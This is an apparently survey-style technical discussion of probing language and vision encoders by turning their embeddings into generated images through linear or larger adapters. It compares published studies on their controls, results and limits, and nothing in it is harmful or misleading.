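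The noun control provides little evidence about colour assignment, because memorising single words doesn't reveal which colour belongs to which object. A possible control for colour swaps the two colours in the targets of a random half of the captions. Unlike the true assignment, these swaps follow no consistent rule, so an adapter that reproduces them nearly as well as the true colours has enough freedom to memorise whole captions.

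A control rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states of a language model would restore the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning restored it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels within each position. In the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control. In a picture probe, sentence position could be a similar shortcut if the first noun in the training captions nearly always names the largest object.

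*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a measure of how little a probe learns by itself. Its probe, which queries a language model through trained prompts, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, even though the study had other evidence that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random tags can't be in the representation. The objection is reasonable because an embedding normally records which word it came from, and the random tag depends only on the word. For an adapter, selectivity is still a useful estimate of what word identity alone could explain, but a low value doesn't show whether the adapter or the encoder made it easy to look up a tag from the word.

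*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they allow the labels to be stored, while also counting the effort needed to learn them. According to the study, this method doesn't need the careful tuning that selective probes require.

### Present, readable and used

There is also a direct argument against simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of how much information an embedding R contains about a property T. For any probe q,

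I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the embedding, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction error in bits. For a property with two equally likely values, H(T) is one bit. A linear probe with an error of 0.6 bits then shows that the embedding contains at least 0.4 bits of information about the property, and a deep probe with an error of 0.1 bits shows that it contains at least 0.9 bits. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex.

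The argument is correct about whether the information is present, but Pimentel and colleagues also show why its presence is not very informative. If an encoder gives every sentence a different set of vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so the embedding contains exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. Even a random encoder would usually meet this condition. Encoders differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

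They also propose comparing an encoder's vectors with context-free vectors for the same words. Vectors from the encoder BERT gave at most 12% more information about the grammatical relations between words than this baseline did. The equivalent for a picture probe is a second adapter trained on the target encoder's context-free lookup vectors. The pictures are evidence of how the encoder handles context only where the first adapter produces better ones than the second.

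GILL illustrates the difference between information that is present and information that is linearly readable. Its linear layer did much worse than the full system on the story test. But when Koh and colleagues gave the full system one special token instead of eight, its score on that test only fell from 0.641 to 0.631. Most of the story information that the transformer used was therefore available in one vector, so the linear layer didn't fail just because it couldn't combine several. It may have been unable to do the computation needed, or it may have learned a rule from short captions that didn't extend to stories. Koh and colleagues favour the second explanation.

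The pictures can't show whether the encoder's own model uses the information. Suppose one direction in a language model's vectors distinguishes "the dog chases the cat" from "the cat chases the dog", and a linear adapter makes the difference visible. To test whether the language model relies on that direction, a researcher would replace its value with the one from the reversed sentence, run the model's remaining layers and check whether the model now names the other animal as the one running away. The picture probe takes the vectors out of the model without running those layers.

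### A linear map in the opposite direction

The closest precedent for the linear picture probe maps images to text. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen six-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. Their method, LiMBeR, uses a single linear layer to turn image vectors into inputs for GPT-J. They trained the layer for 15,000 steps on about three million captioned images, sending the captioning error back through the language model. This corresponds to training a picture probe through its generator.

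The three encoders differed in how much help from language they received in training. CLIP learned from full captions, NF-ResNet50 learned to sort images into named categories, and BEIT-Large learned to fill in hidden parts of images without labels. The experiments also included NF-ResNet50 and BEIT with random weights, and a version of BEIT with additional training on image classification.

| Image encoder | CIDEr-D on COCO | CLIPScore on COCO | Captions naming the right animal |
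|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 76.2 | 59% |
| BEIT with classification training | 51.0 | 74.2 | – |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 68.9 | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 63.6 | 13% |
| BEIT, random weights | 5.2 | 48.8 | – |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | 4.8 | 49.5 | 0.4% |

CIDEr-D is higher when a caption shares informative words with human captions, and CLIPScore measures how well a caption's meaning matches the image. The last column comes from a separate set of about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal.

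The random encoders are the most important control here. Their linear layers had just as much training, and GPT-J still wrote fluent captions, but the captions had little to do with the images. The layer and GPT-J therefore can't explain the trained encoders' results on their own. Between the two trained versions of BEIT, which share an architecture, classification training more than doubled the CIDEr-D score.

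When BEIT led GPT-J to name the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one as in CLIP's mistakes. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT transmits coarse visual properties but not the categories that words name. They checked this by training linear classifiers directly on the image vectors. BEIT's vectors again yielded less fine-grained information than those of the other two trained encoders, so the fault was not only in the connection to GPT-J.

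Fluent output was sometimes misleading. Given four worked examples, GPT-J correctly answered 36.99% of questions about images without any image input, but only 31.72% with BEIT's vectors. Merullo and colleagues also warn that once GPT-J has recognised a beach, its output may include a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. The encoders also supplied different numbers of vectors, from two for NF-ResNet50 to 196 for BEIT, so their ranking doesn't depend only on what each vector contains.

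A random text encoder would be a harder control to beat than the random image encoders in LiMBeR. A random image encoder spreads the visual evidence for a dog across its output, but a random text encoder can still give the word "dog" nearly the same vector each time. A linear adapter could learn these vectors one by one, and the generator could then draw many objects correctly. If so, the gap between trained and random encoders would be much smaller with an image generator than in LiMBeR, at least for single objects.

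Merullo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that image and language models represent concepts in similar ways. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, challenge this kind of inference. They made artificial vectors by choosing a random centre for each class and scattering points around it, then trained a restricted linear connection from these vectors into a frozen image classifier. When the connection was made at the third block or later, the classifier put between 96.59% and 100% of the vectors in their assigned classes, compared with its 76.13% accuracy on real images.

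A second experiment by Smith and colleagues is closer to a picture probe. They connected an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a frozen decoder trained on handwritten digits, and the decoder drew recognisable digits from shirts and bags. The connection had learned to assign clusters of clothing to digits. A clear picture of an object is therefore weak evidence if the training captions fall into a few well-separated groups. A correct picture of a new combination is stronger evidence. If an adapter trained on red cubes and blue spheres lets the generator draw a blue cube correctly, the adapter can't have relied on one cluster per caption.

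### Where a frozen model makes sense of the mapped vectors

LiMBeR shows that a language model can use linearly mapped image vectors, but not how it uses them. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They trained a linear adapter between a frozen CLIP image encoder and a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. The resulting system was usable, with 72.57% accuracy on a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture.

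Because Gemma's weights hadn't changed, Venhoff and colleagues could examine it with existing sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, many of which have a short written description. For each layer, they measured how well the dictionary rebuilt the image vectors and how many features it needed. They also asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched anything in the image. All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the image vectors don't match Gemma's language features in the early layers and that the frozen model aligns them later.

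Newer work suggests that the mismatch depends partly on how it is measured. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image vectors with the vectors of words in full sentences, such as "stories" in a phrase about a tall building. Across 15 systems and all the layers studied, this method made 68% of image vectors interpretable, while a common method that compares each vector with the model's output vocabulary made 24% interpretable. At the input, image vectors most resembled text vectors from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. Most of the adapters in the study had three layers, but linear ones also gave interpretable vectors.

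Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, also found meaning early on, in a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. Using a method that accounts for how later layers transform each vector, they could read "dog" from the dog's part of an image at layer 12 of 78. A linear classifier could already separate objects from background almost perfectly in the adapter's output. They attribute this to the image encoder and the adapter together, and can't easily tell how much each contributed because the adapter is a nonlinear network with 50 million weights. A linear adapter would have made their separate contributions clearer.

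These results suggest that a mapped vector can be useful in a picture probe without resembling the native vector of any single word, so looking up its nearest neighbour in CLIP's vocabulary could make a working adapter look broken.

### Comparing encoders through larger adapters

Developers often compare text encoders by training an image generator on each one and scoring the pictures. Zeng and colleagues found that the adapter can influence the result as much as the encoder does. Their standard set-up passes the vectors of one encoder, T5Gemma-2B, through a nonlinear adapter with 2.6 million weights. They tried adding two other encoders, repeating the same encoder, and replacing the adapter with a transformer block of 17.2 million weights.

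| Text input to the generator | Following prompts (DPG) | Drawing long texts (LongText) |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder, small adapter | 84.66 | 0.211 |
| The same encoder twice, shared small adapter | 84.93 | 0.225 |
| The same encoder twice, separate small adapters | 85.09 | 0.309 |
| Three encoders, small adapters | 85.37 | 0.272 |
| One encoder, transformer adapter | 86.33 | 0.414 |
| Three encoders, transformer adapters | 86.47 | 0.491 |

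Repeating an encoder adds no information about the prompt, yet the scores improved when each copy had its own adapter. A larger adapter on one encoder raised scores more than two additional encoders did. With the larger adapter in place, the additional encoders made little difference to prompt following, though they still helped with long texts.

A better picture doesn't necessarily mean a richer encoder, because a large adapter can do some of the processing itself. Suppose encoder A represents which colour belongs to which object in a simple form, while encoder B only records the words and their order. A large adapter, such as the transformer in LDGen, might work out each object's colour from B's vectors and make the two encoders look equally good. A linear adapter would be more likely to reveal the difference. But it could also make B seem to lack the colour information when B holds it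 in a more complicated form.

A larger adapter doesn't always hide the differences between text encoders. When Zeng and colleagues repeated their comparison of encoders with an adapter of two transformer blocks, the ranking stayed largely the same, with the T5Gemma families strongest and a modern relative of CLIP weakest. The larger adapter's benefit didn't come simply from having more weights, since adding a similar transformer block to the image features helped much less. However, these generators were trained together with their adapters. In a probe, only the adapter is trained, so a large one probably compensates more for a poor encoder, though nobody has measured the effect with a frozen generator.

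A researcher can look for this kind of compensation by fitting both a linear and a larger adapter to encoders A and B, using the same captions and frozen generator. If A beats B with the linear adapter but the gap closes with the larger one, the encoders probably differ in how they arrange the information. If B is worse with both, it may lack the information, or neither adapter may have learned to pass it to the generator.

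## What have generated images shown about text encoders?

Researchers have used a design very close to the pure probe at least once, to compare encoders like CLIP's with encoders like BERT, which learn from text alone. They trained a single linear layer to turn each encoder's vectors into prompts for an image generator, then generated images from both. Most of the detailed evidence comes from studies that change this design by using a larger adapter, using no trained adapter, or having the model under study generate the images itself.

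### Swapping the encoder and keeping the generator

In *GlueGen*, Qin, Yu and colleagues attached new text encoders to an existing latent diffusion model, whose native BERT-like encoder had been trained together with the image network. Their adapter, GlueNet, has about 51 million weights in a stack of nonlinear layers, some of which mix information between tokens.

GlueNet learns from captions alone, mainly by regression onto the native encoder's vectors. A second network reconstructs the new encoder's vectors from GlueNet's output, and training also penalises reconstruction errors, so GlueNet can't simply discard information that the native encoder lacks. A third loss rewards output that a classifier can't distinguish from native vectors.

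To see what each loss contributed, Qin and colleagues connected T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, to the image generator and generated pictures for 5,000 MS-COCO captions. Without alignment, T5's vectors produced nonsense, with a CLIP score of 10.75 at a guidance weight of 5. The squared error alone raised the score to 23.01, and adding the other two losses raised it only to 23.24. Plain regression produced nearly all of the improvement, which is encouraging for a linear probe, although the map they fitted was a deep network.

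They then aligned five encoders with the same unchanged image network. Each cell gives the CLIP score (higher is better) and then the FID (lower is better):

| Text encoder | Parameters | Guidance 1.5 | Guidance 5 | Guidance 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 19.42 / 37.46 | 21.97 / 55.35 | 22.68 / 55.21 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 20.03 / 34.06 | 22.85 / 45.88 | 23.25 / 48.96 |
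| CLIP text encoder | 123 million | 19.02 / 38.93 | 21.85 / 47.32 | 22.38 / 49.66 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 19.78 / 35.17 | 22.76 / 47.91 | 23.23 / 50.02 |
| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 20.67 / 32.80 | 23.24 / 45.48 | 23.74 / 48.51 |

The largest encoder does best, but the choice of encoder affects the score less than the guidance weight or the amount of adapter training data. The best and worst encoders are never more than 1.65 points apart, while raising the guidance weight from 1.5 to 7.5 adds more than three points for every encoder. T5-3B, the best encoder in the table, scored 23.71 after GlueNet had trained on 116 million captions, 23.24 after 18 million and 20.92 after 5 million, which would have placed it last.

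The CLIP text encoder has the lowest CLIP score at every guidance weight, even though it is the only one of the five that learned from images. Qin and colleagues attribute this to a larger gap between CLIP's vectors and those of text-only models like BERT. If they are right, the ranking partly measures how closely each encoder resembles the generator's native encoder, and it might change with a generator trained on CLIP's vectors.

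When a smaller GlueNet with 34 million weights connected T5-3B to the generator, the pictures were wrong for complex prompts, such as a standing penguin with a dog's head. The larger GlueNet did better. The encoder and generator were the same in both tests, so the failures came from the smaller adapter. A researcher who had tested only that adapter could have concluded that T5 doesn't record which head belongs on which body.

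A frozen generator may also hide an encoder's strengths. T5-3B has about six times as many parameters as the native encoder, yet swapping it in slightly worsened the FID on MS-COCO, from 13.55 to 14.32. The T5 version outperformed the original system, with an FID of 12.05, only after Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the image network on 116 million captioned images. The vectors from T5 did not change, but the fine-tuned network could make better use of them.

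Similar adapters let Stable Diffusion generate images from captions in other languages and from sounds. Qin and colleagues aligned the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa with CLIP for five languages, using about two million translated sentences per language. The images matched their captions about as well as when a translation model first turned the captions into English (23.67 against 23.64). But each language had its own adapter, which could have learned much of the translation itself. Training an adapter only on English captions and testing it on French ones would show whether XLM-RoBERTa gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors.

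The sound adapter was trained on city recordings in ten classes, such as dog barking and car horns. Its targets were the text vectors of the class labels, so it only had to map ten groups of sounds to ten prompts. A clear picture of a dog therefore shows little more than that the audio encoder separates barking from the other nine classes.

Koh and colleagues compared GILL, which connects the language model OPT-6.7B to Stable Diffusion, with Stable Diffusion using its own encoder. They gave both systems dialogues in which two people discuss a picture neither system has seen, then measured how similar the generated image was to the real one. GILL scored lower than Stable Diffusion after one question and answer (0.528 to 0.552), but higher after ten rounds (0.645 to 0.622). The language model's vectors evidently hold usable information from long dialogues, even though the adapter was trained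 only on image captions. Some of GILL's advantage may be due to length alone, because longer dialogues exceed the 77-token limit of Stable Diffusion's encoder.

### Using pictures to test negation

Average scores over thousands of captions reveal little about which property of a text an encoder records. In *TNG-CLIP*, Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025) used generated pictures to test one such property, negation. CLIP often treats "a street with no cars" much like "a street with cars". Cai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on captions that mention something absent from the picture, left the image encoder unchanged, and then put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5.

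For the test, GPT-4o rewrote MS-COCO captions into 2,000 prompts that name something to draw and something to leave out, such as a woman in a car who is not holding a dog. GPT-4o then answered two questions about each picture. A picture counted as correct only if it showed the wanted content and left out the unwanted content.

The generator's text encoder comes from the CLIP model ViT-L/14, and a fine-tuned copy of that encoder works with the generator without an adapter. Several competing encoders were available only as versions of the smaller ViT-B/32, whose vectors have a different length. For these, Cai and colleagues trained a nonlinear projector on MS-COCO captions to imitate the output of the ViT-L/14 text encoder.

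| Training of the text encoder | ViT-L/14, no adapter | ViT-B/32 with projector |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 32.60% | 28.25% |
| CoN-CLIP | 28.40% | 24.05% |
| NegCLIP | – | 33.85% |
| CLIP tuned on CC12M-NegFull | – | 36.95% |
| TNG-CLIP | 45.65% | 41.70% |

TNG-CLIP loses 3.95 points when the smaller encoder and the projector replace the matching encoder. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the loss. Because the encoder's size also changed, the projection could account for all of the loss or very little of it. To separate the two causes, a researcher could use an independently trained encoder of the same size as ViT-L/14, which would still need the projector.

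The other two encoders in both columns lose 4.35 points each. All three lose a similar amount, which suggests that the change lowers scores generally and doesn't remove negation in particular. TNG-CLIP beats original CLIP by 13.05 points without a projector and by 13.45 points with one. This is a reason to trust a picture probe's comparisons between encoders that share an adapter design more than its absolute score for any one encoder.

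Projected TNG-CLIP also beat Stable Diffusion's own encoder, by 41.70% to 32.60%, although the projector was trained to imitate that encoder. TNG-CLIP probably represents "a street with no cars" by weakening the car content of its vectors, which makes them more like those for "an empty street". The projector learned from ordinary captions how to pass on more or less car content, so it wouldn't need a separate signal for negation. The result would then be consistent with the earlier argument that regression passes on only what helps to predict the native vectors.

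Stable Diffusion drew the wanted objects less often with TNG-CLIP than with its original encoder, but it also drew the unwanted ones far less often. Part of TNG-CLIP's lead in the combined score may therefore come from the generator drawing fewer objects overall.

A fine-tuned text encoder can do better on a caption test but worse in an image generator. Cai and colleagues report that CoN-CLIP scored 74.15% on a test of choosing between "there is" and "there is no" captions for an image, compared with 65.16% for the original CLIP. In Stable Diffusion, however, CoN-CLIP did worse than the original. One possible reason is that fine-tuning improved the end-of-text vector, the only one that CLIP's training optimises directly, but shifted the other vectors away from those the generator was trained on.

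### Watching an encoder build up a sentence

All of these comparisons use an encoder's final output. *Diffusion Lens* applies the same idea to earlier layers, using two generators with their native encoders: Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose encoder is a large CLIP model, and Deep Floyd, whose encoder is T5-XXL.

The method passed the vectors from each layer, including the padding, through the encoder's final normalisation. The pictures were meaningless without this step. The method trains no new weights, so no adapter could learn patterns from captions and add them to the picture.

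The researchers generated images from every fourth layer of the text encoder, using four seeds for each prompt. Ten annotators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a dog, and GPT-4V supplied 37% of the roughly 66,560 answers. The annotators agreed well about familiar animals, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa was only 0.48 when they judged whether one of two objects was present, probably because early layers often produced blends of both. The researchers also told annotators to answer generously, so the layer at which an object first appears is uncertain.

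The main results include only prompts for which all the final-layer pictures were correct, so they describe how successful pictures form but don't measure how often the encoders succeed.

In Deep Floyd, single objects became recognisable between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and two objects with two colours between 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, "a yellow dolphin" by layer 16, and "a pink snail and an orange donut" only at layer 24. In earlier layers, the pictures often had the right colours and objects in the wrong combinations. Spatial relations also came late. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds made of frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. The researchers describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", which holds the ideas in a sentence without the relations between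 them.

They also compared how the two encoders handle grammar. In "a cat on a sofa", "sofa" depends grammatically on "cat", so "cat" is the main noun. They sorted MS-COCO captions by whether the main noun came first or second, took 40 from each group, and recorded which noun appeared in the pictures at an earlier layer, or a tie if neither did.

| Encoder | Position of main noun | First noun appeared earlier | Second noun appeared earlier |
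|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | First | 50.8% | 33.87% |
| T5 | Second | 35.50% | 51.60% |
| CLIP | First | 58.4% | 23.80% |
| CLIP | Second | 54.90% | 27.90% |

With T5, the main noun tended to appear earlier wherever it stood in the caption, while with CLIP the first noun tended to appear earlier. This suggests that T5 is more sensitive to grammar and CLIP to word order. But the sample was only 40 captions, so some of T5's differences of about 17 points could be chance. The two encoders also fed different image generators, so the contrast may partly reflect how each generator handles syntax.

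Rare concepts appeared in later layers than common ones. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to sort animals into familiar ones, such as the kangaroo, and unfamiliar ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope. Familiar animals appeared as early as layer 8, but accurate pictures of unfamiliar animals came mostly from the top layers. With T5, the pictures often showed some animal first, then a mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture already resembled the right species, and later layers mainly refined it. In pictures of 30 celebrities, a human figure appeared in early layers and a recognisable face only in the final ones.

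Pictures generated from intermediate layers can also help locate failures. When the final picture for a coloured object or a spatial relation was wrong, an earlier layer had produced a correct one about 80% of the time. This seldom happened for rare animals and famous people, presumably because the encoder had never learned what they look like. With "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced the green cat and the blue rocket separately, but the last layer failed to combine them. With "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

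A relation may appear late in the images because the encoder computes it late, or because the encoder computes it early but stores it in a form that the image network can't read, since that network was trained only on final-layer vectors. A trained linear adapter could help decide between these explanations. A researcher would fit one matrix per layer to predict the final vectors, then generate the images again. If "a pink snail and an orange donut" came out right from layer 8, the information was already in that layer, in different coordinates. An adapter would also let researchers send T5 and CLIP vectors into the same generator, which would remove the difference between image networks from the grammar comparison.

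A learned projection can also add information, which the researchers give as a reason to avoid training. An adapter for layer 4 trained on captions about dik-diks could learn to turn the vector for that word directly into the final vector for a small antelope. The generator would then draw the animal correctly from layer 4, even though the encoder only computes its appearance much later. Leaving the tested animals out of the training captions, as in the zebra example, would prevent this.

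### Decoding CLIP's image vectors

Researchers have inspected embeddings by generating images from them since at least DALL-E 2, which OpenAI presented in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). Its "prior" network turns a caption into a CLIP image vector, and its diffusion decoder turns that vector into a picture. A user can also skip the prior by encoding an existing photograph with CLIP and decoding the resulting vector. Anything the new picture shares with the photograph must have come through the vector, so comparing the two shows which features CLIP records and which it ignores.

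The best-known example is an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod". CLIP's classifier assigns nearly all its probability to "iPod". But *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* reports that the decoder still produced Granny Smith apples from the image's embedding, even when the classifier's probability for "Granny Smith" was close to zero. The embedding contained information about the apple that the classifier's comparison of image and text vectors did not reveal, so a failed classification is poor evidence that an embedding lacks something.

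The same study rebuilt CLIP's vectors from increasing numbers of principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) and decoded each version from the same starting noise. The first components determined the kind of scene, such as food with some container, and later ones added the particular objects and their exact shapes.

This matters for a linear adapter because ridge regression weakens the smaller components most. If the training vectors have a total squared spread s along one principal component, the penalty λ multiplies that component's contribution by

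s / (s + λ)

With λ = 10, a component with s = 990 keeps 99% of its effect, while one with s = 10 keeps half. If text vectors are organised like CLIP's image vectors, a strong penalty will degrade the details of a picture before it affects the general scene. A researcher who sees the right kind of scene with the wrong objects should try a smaller λ before attributing the errors to the encoder.

DALL-E 2's decoder was trained on CLIP image vectors, so it needed no adapter. Because it takes image vectors rather than text vectors, it is a precedent only for the decoding half of the probe.

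### When a model draws its own hidden states

Some newer systems handle both text and images in one network, so the generator can read the model's text vectors without a separate adapter. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) relies on this to look for ideas that a model uses but never writes down. A model that answers "Africa" when asked where the biggest land animal lives presumably represents an elephant at some point. The paper's method, V-Lens, takes the vector at the word "animal" and puts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the same model then draws the picture.

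Vectors from different layers have different averages and spreads, so V-Lens first adjusts them. Let h be the vector from layer ℓ, and let R be the layer where the drawing request receives it. The adjusted vector is

v = μ_R + s_R · D(h − μ_ℓ) / ‖D(h − μ_ℓ)‖

Here μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average vectors at the two layers. D is a diagonal matrix that rescales each coordinate from its usual spread at layer ℓ to its usual spread at layer R, and s_R is a typical distance from the average at layer R. All these numbers come from ordinary text, with nothing fitted to pictures. Apart from the step that fixes the length, this is a linear adapter with one weight per coordinate.

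Braun and colleagues compared this with other ways of carrying the vector across. They used questions that three of the models had answered correctly, and counted how often the unnamed object appeared in a picture:

| What goes into the drawing request | Share of questions with the right object |
|---|---|
| The word alone, without its hidden state | 0.03 |
| Hidden state after final normalisation, as in *Diffusion Lens* | 0.11 |
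| Unchanged hidden state | 0.25 |
| Hidden state after a full matrix built from the model's derivatives | 0.27 |
| V-Lens | 0.33 |

The first row is a control. When the word "animal" went into the request without its context, the elephant almost never appeared, so the generator's tendencies can't explain the other results. The low score for final normalisation doesn't undermine *Diffusion Lens*, because that paper's image network was trained on normalised vectors. In two of the three models here, normalisation left the vectors at 15% or less of their usual size, and correcting the size didn't help those models much. A step that works for one generator may therefore be useless for another. The differences between the last three rows are small for a test with 30 to 39 questions per model.

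Two further tests kept the word the same and changed only its context. In one, a sentence used the same word twice with different meanings, such as "seal" for the animal and for a piece of wax, and both pictures had to be right. BAGEL, one of the unified models, succeeded for 12.5 of 20 words on average over the two orders, and three others succeeded for 15. Swapping the labels at random would give about 6 to 8. The drawing request was otherwise identical, so the difference between the pictures came from the hidden states.

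The other test used pairs of descriptions that ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree. The four models each got both pictures right in only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, and only two did clearly better than chance. Drawing the right meaning of an ambiguous word seems much easier than drawing an object that the text describes but doesn't name.

The result also depended heavily on the layer. Just before the model Show-o2 gave its answer, the unnamed object was visible for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. By the last layer, the vector presumably held the upcoming answer instead of the step that led to it. This fits the earlier advice against reading only the last layer of a language model.

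These pictures isolate the hidden state less well than a probe with a separate generator would. In BAGEL, the vector enters the drawing request at layer 8 of 28, and the remaining layers keep processing it as text, so a picture of an elephant may depend on reasoning done after the vector is inserted.

A failed picture is even harder to interpret. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", "it" refers to the sandwich, but if "ate" is changed to "lit", "it" refers to the candle. Several models often answered questions about such sentences correctly, yet neither BAGEL nor HunyuanImage-3.0 drew both objects correctly for any of 20 such pairs. Braun and colleagues therefore warn that a failed picture doesn't establish that the information is missing from the hidden state.

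They then trained small additions to the text layers so that the vector at "it" would produce the right picture. On new sentences, BAGEL's success rate rose from 2% to 86%, and HunyuanImage-3.0's from 6% to 86%. This shows that the generators could draw the right objects once the vectors had a suitable form. Because the training changed the encoder itself, the new pictures are not evidence about what the original vectors contained.

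### Pictures that have to carry the information back

In all the methods so far, the picture is the final output, so no later step depends on whether it is complete. In *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, Furuichi and Phan (2026) made the language model rely on the picture. They split LFM3-1.7B, a 24-layer model, after layer 14. A small network converts each token's vector of 2,048 numbers into a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in 32 colours. A second network converts the picture back into a vector, which the remaining layers then process.

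No image generator is involved, so no generator prior can add a background or a missing object. However, both networks are nonlinear, with about 12.6 million weights between them, and the recognisable pictures come from a fixed set. Furuichi and Phan matched each vector to the closest of 1,613 concepts and trained the first network to produce that concept's symbol. A clear picture of a ram is therefore much like the output of a classifier with 1,613 labels, and it can't reveal a combination that no symbol shows.

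Making the pictures recognisable damaged the language model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 19.5 for the original model. Passing every vector through pixels raised it to only 20.8 when the pixels could look like anything. When they also had to resemble the symbols, perplexity rose to 26.2, and further training of the later layers reduced it to 24.5. The pixels can hold most of the information the model needs, but much of it doesn't fit into a picture a person can recognise.

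The most recognisable pictures also contained details that people would overlook. Furuichi and Phan took the positions where the pixels best matched their symbol and gave random colours to 1% of the pixels, about ten per picture. Similarity to the symbol fell only from 0.898 to 0.880, but perplexity rose from 41.2 to 84.1. With 5% of the pixels changed, similarity was still 0.813, but perplexity reached 727. Pictures that look alike to a person can therefore lead the model to very different predictions.

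The visible content did have some influence on the model's predictions. In the prompt "My favorite animal is the", Furuichi and Phan replaced the picture at the last word with another concept's symbol. The model's most likely next word changed from "elephant" to "bird" after a picture of a bird, and even to "milk" after a picture of milk. Before such replacements, the new concept's word had a median rank between 754 and 1,332, depending on the prompt and position. Over 72 replacements, it entered the model's ten most likely words 37 times and came first in 14 of those. In the other 35 trials, the word stayed outside the top ten, even though any person would recognise the picture.

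## Do other ways of reading the embedding agree with the pictures?

When a picture shows a blue cube instead of a red one, the mistake could come from the encoder, the adapter or the generator. Readouts that need no image generator can help narrow down the source. If another method recovers the right colour from the same embedding, the encoder is not at fault. Researchers have rarely applied two methods to exactly the same vectors, but in a few cases they have applied both to the same encoders.

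### Recovering the caption

Recovering the original text from an embedding is a demanding test of what the embedding contains. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained T5-large to reconstruct a caption from a text encoder's pooled vector, which is passed to T5 through a linear layer and a normalisation step. They trained on about three million captions from the web and tested on 18,100 short prompts. Many of these prompts combine nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so the decoder can't recover them just by producing likely captions. A prompt counts as recovered only if every word matches.

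The table compares the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which Stable Diffusion 1.x uses, with SBERT, a sentence encoder trained only on text. Both output 768 numbers.

| Type of prompt | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| "a cat" | 33.0% | 54.0% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 23.6% | 32.8% |
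| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| "a cat that is not orange" | 10.4% | 32.8% |
| "a cat yawning and a dog stretching" | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| "two cats" | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Kamath and colleagues also trained an encoder specifically to produce vectors that T5 can decode. It reached 92.9% on the prompts without numbers or negation, where CLIP averaged 28.5%, so a single vector can hold such sentences.

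Some of the failures come from the decoder. It tended to add details to the shortest prompts, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", so it recovered "a cat" less often than "an orange cat". This tendency is the text equivalent of a generator prior. The decoder also turned "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which counts as an error even though the number is right. CLIP therefore probably represents numbers somewhat better than the 3.0% figure suggests.

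Word order caused many of the remaining errors. Kamath and colleagues tested prompts where each attribute has to go with the right object. Among outputs that contained all the right words, the order was wrong in 55.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14, 44.2% for SBERT and 37.2% for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to reject captions with swapped words. Guessing between two possible arrangements would be wrong half the time.

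Linear classifiers can recover which colour belongs to which object from CLIP's text vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each object to predict that object's attribute. The classifiers did significantly better on CLIP's text vectors than on control vectors built like a bag of words, which ignore the pairing. The control still reached an accuracy of 0.85, so CLIP's results should be compared with that figure rather than with chance. The classifiers probably succeeded where T5 failed because they were trained on labels for exactly this property, whereas ordinary web captions give a decoder little practice with swapped attributes.

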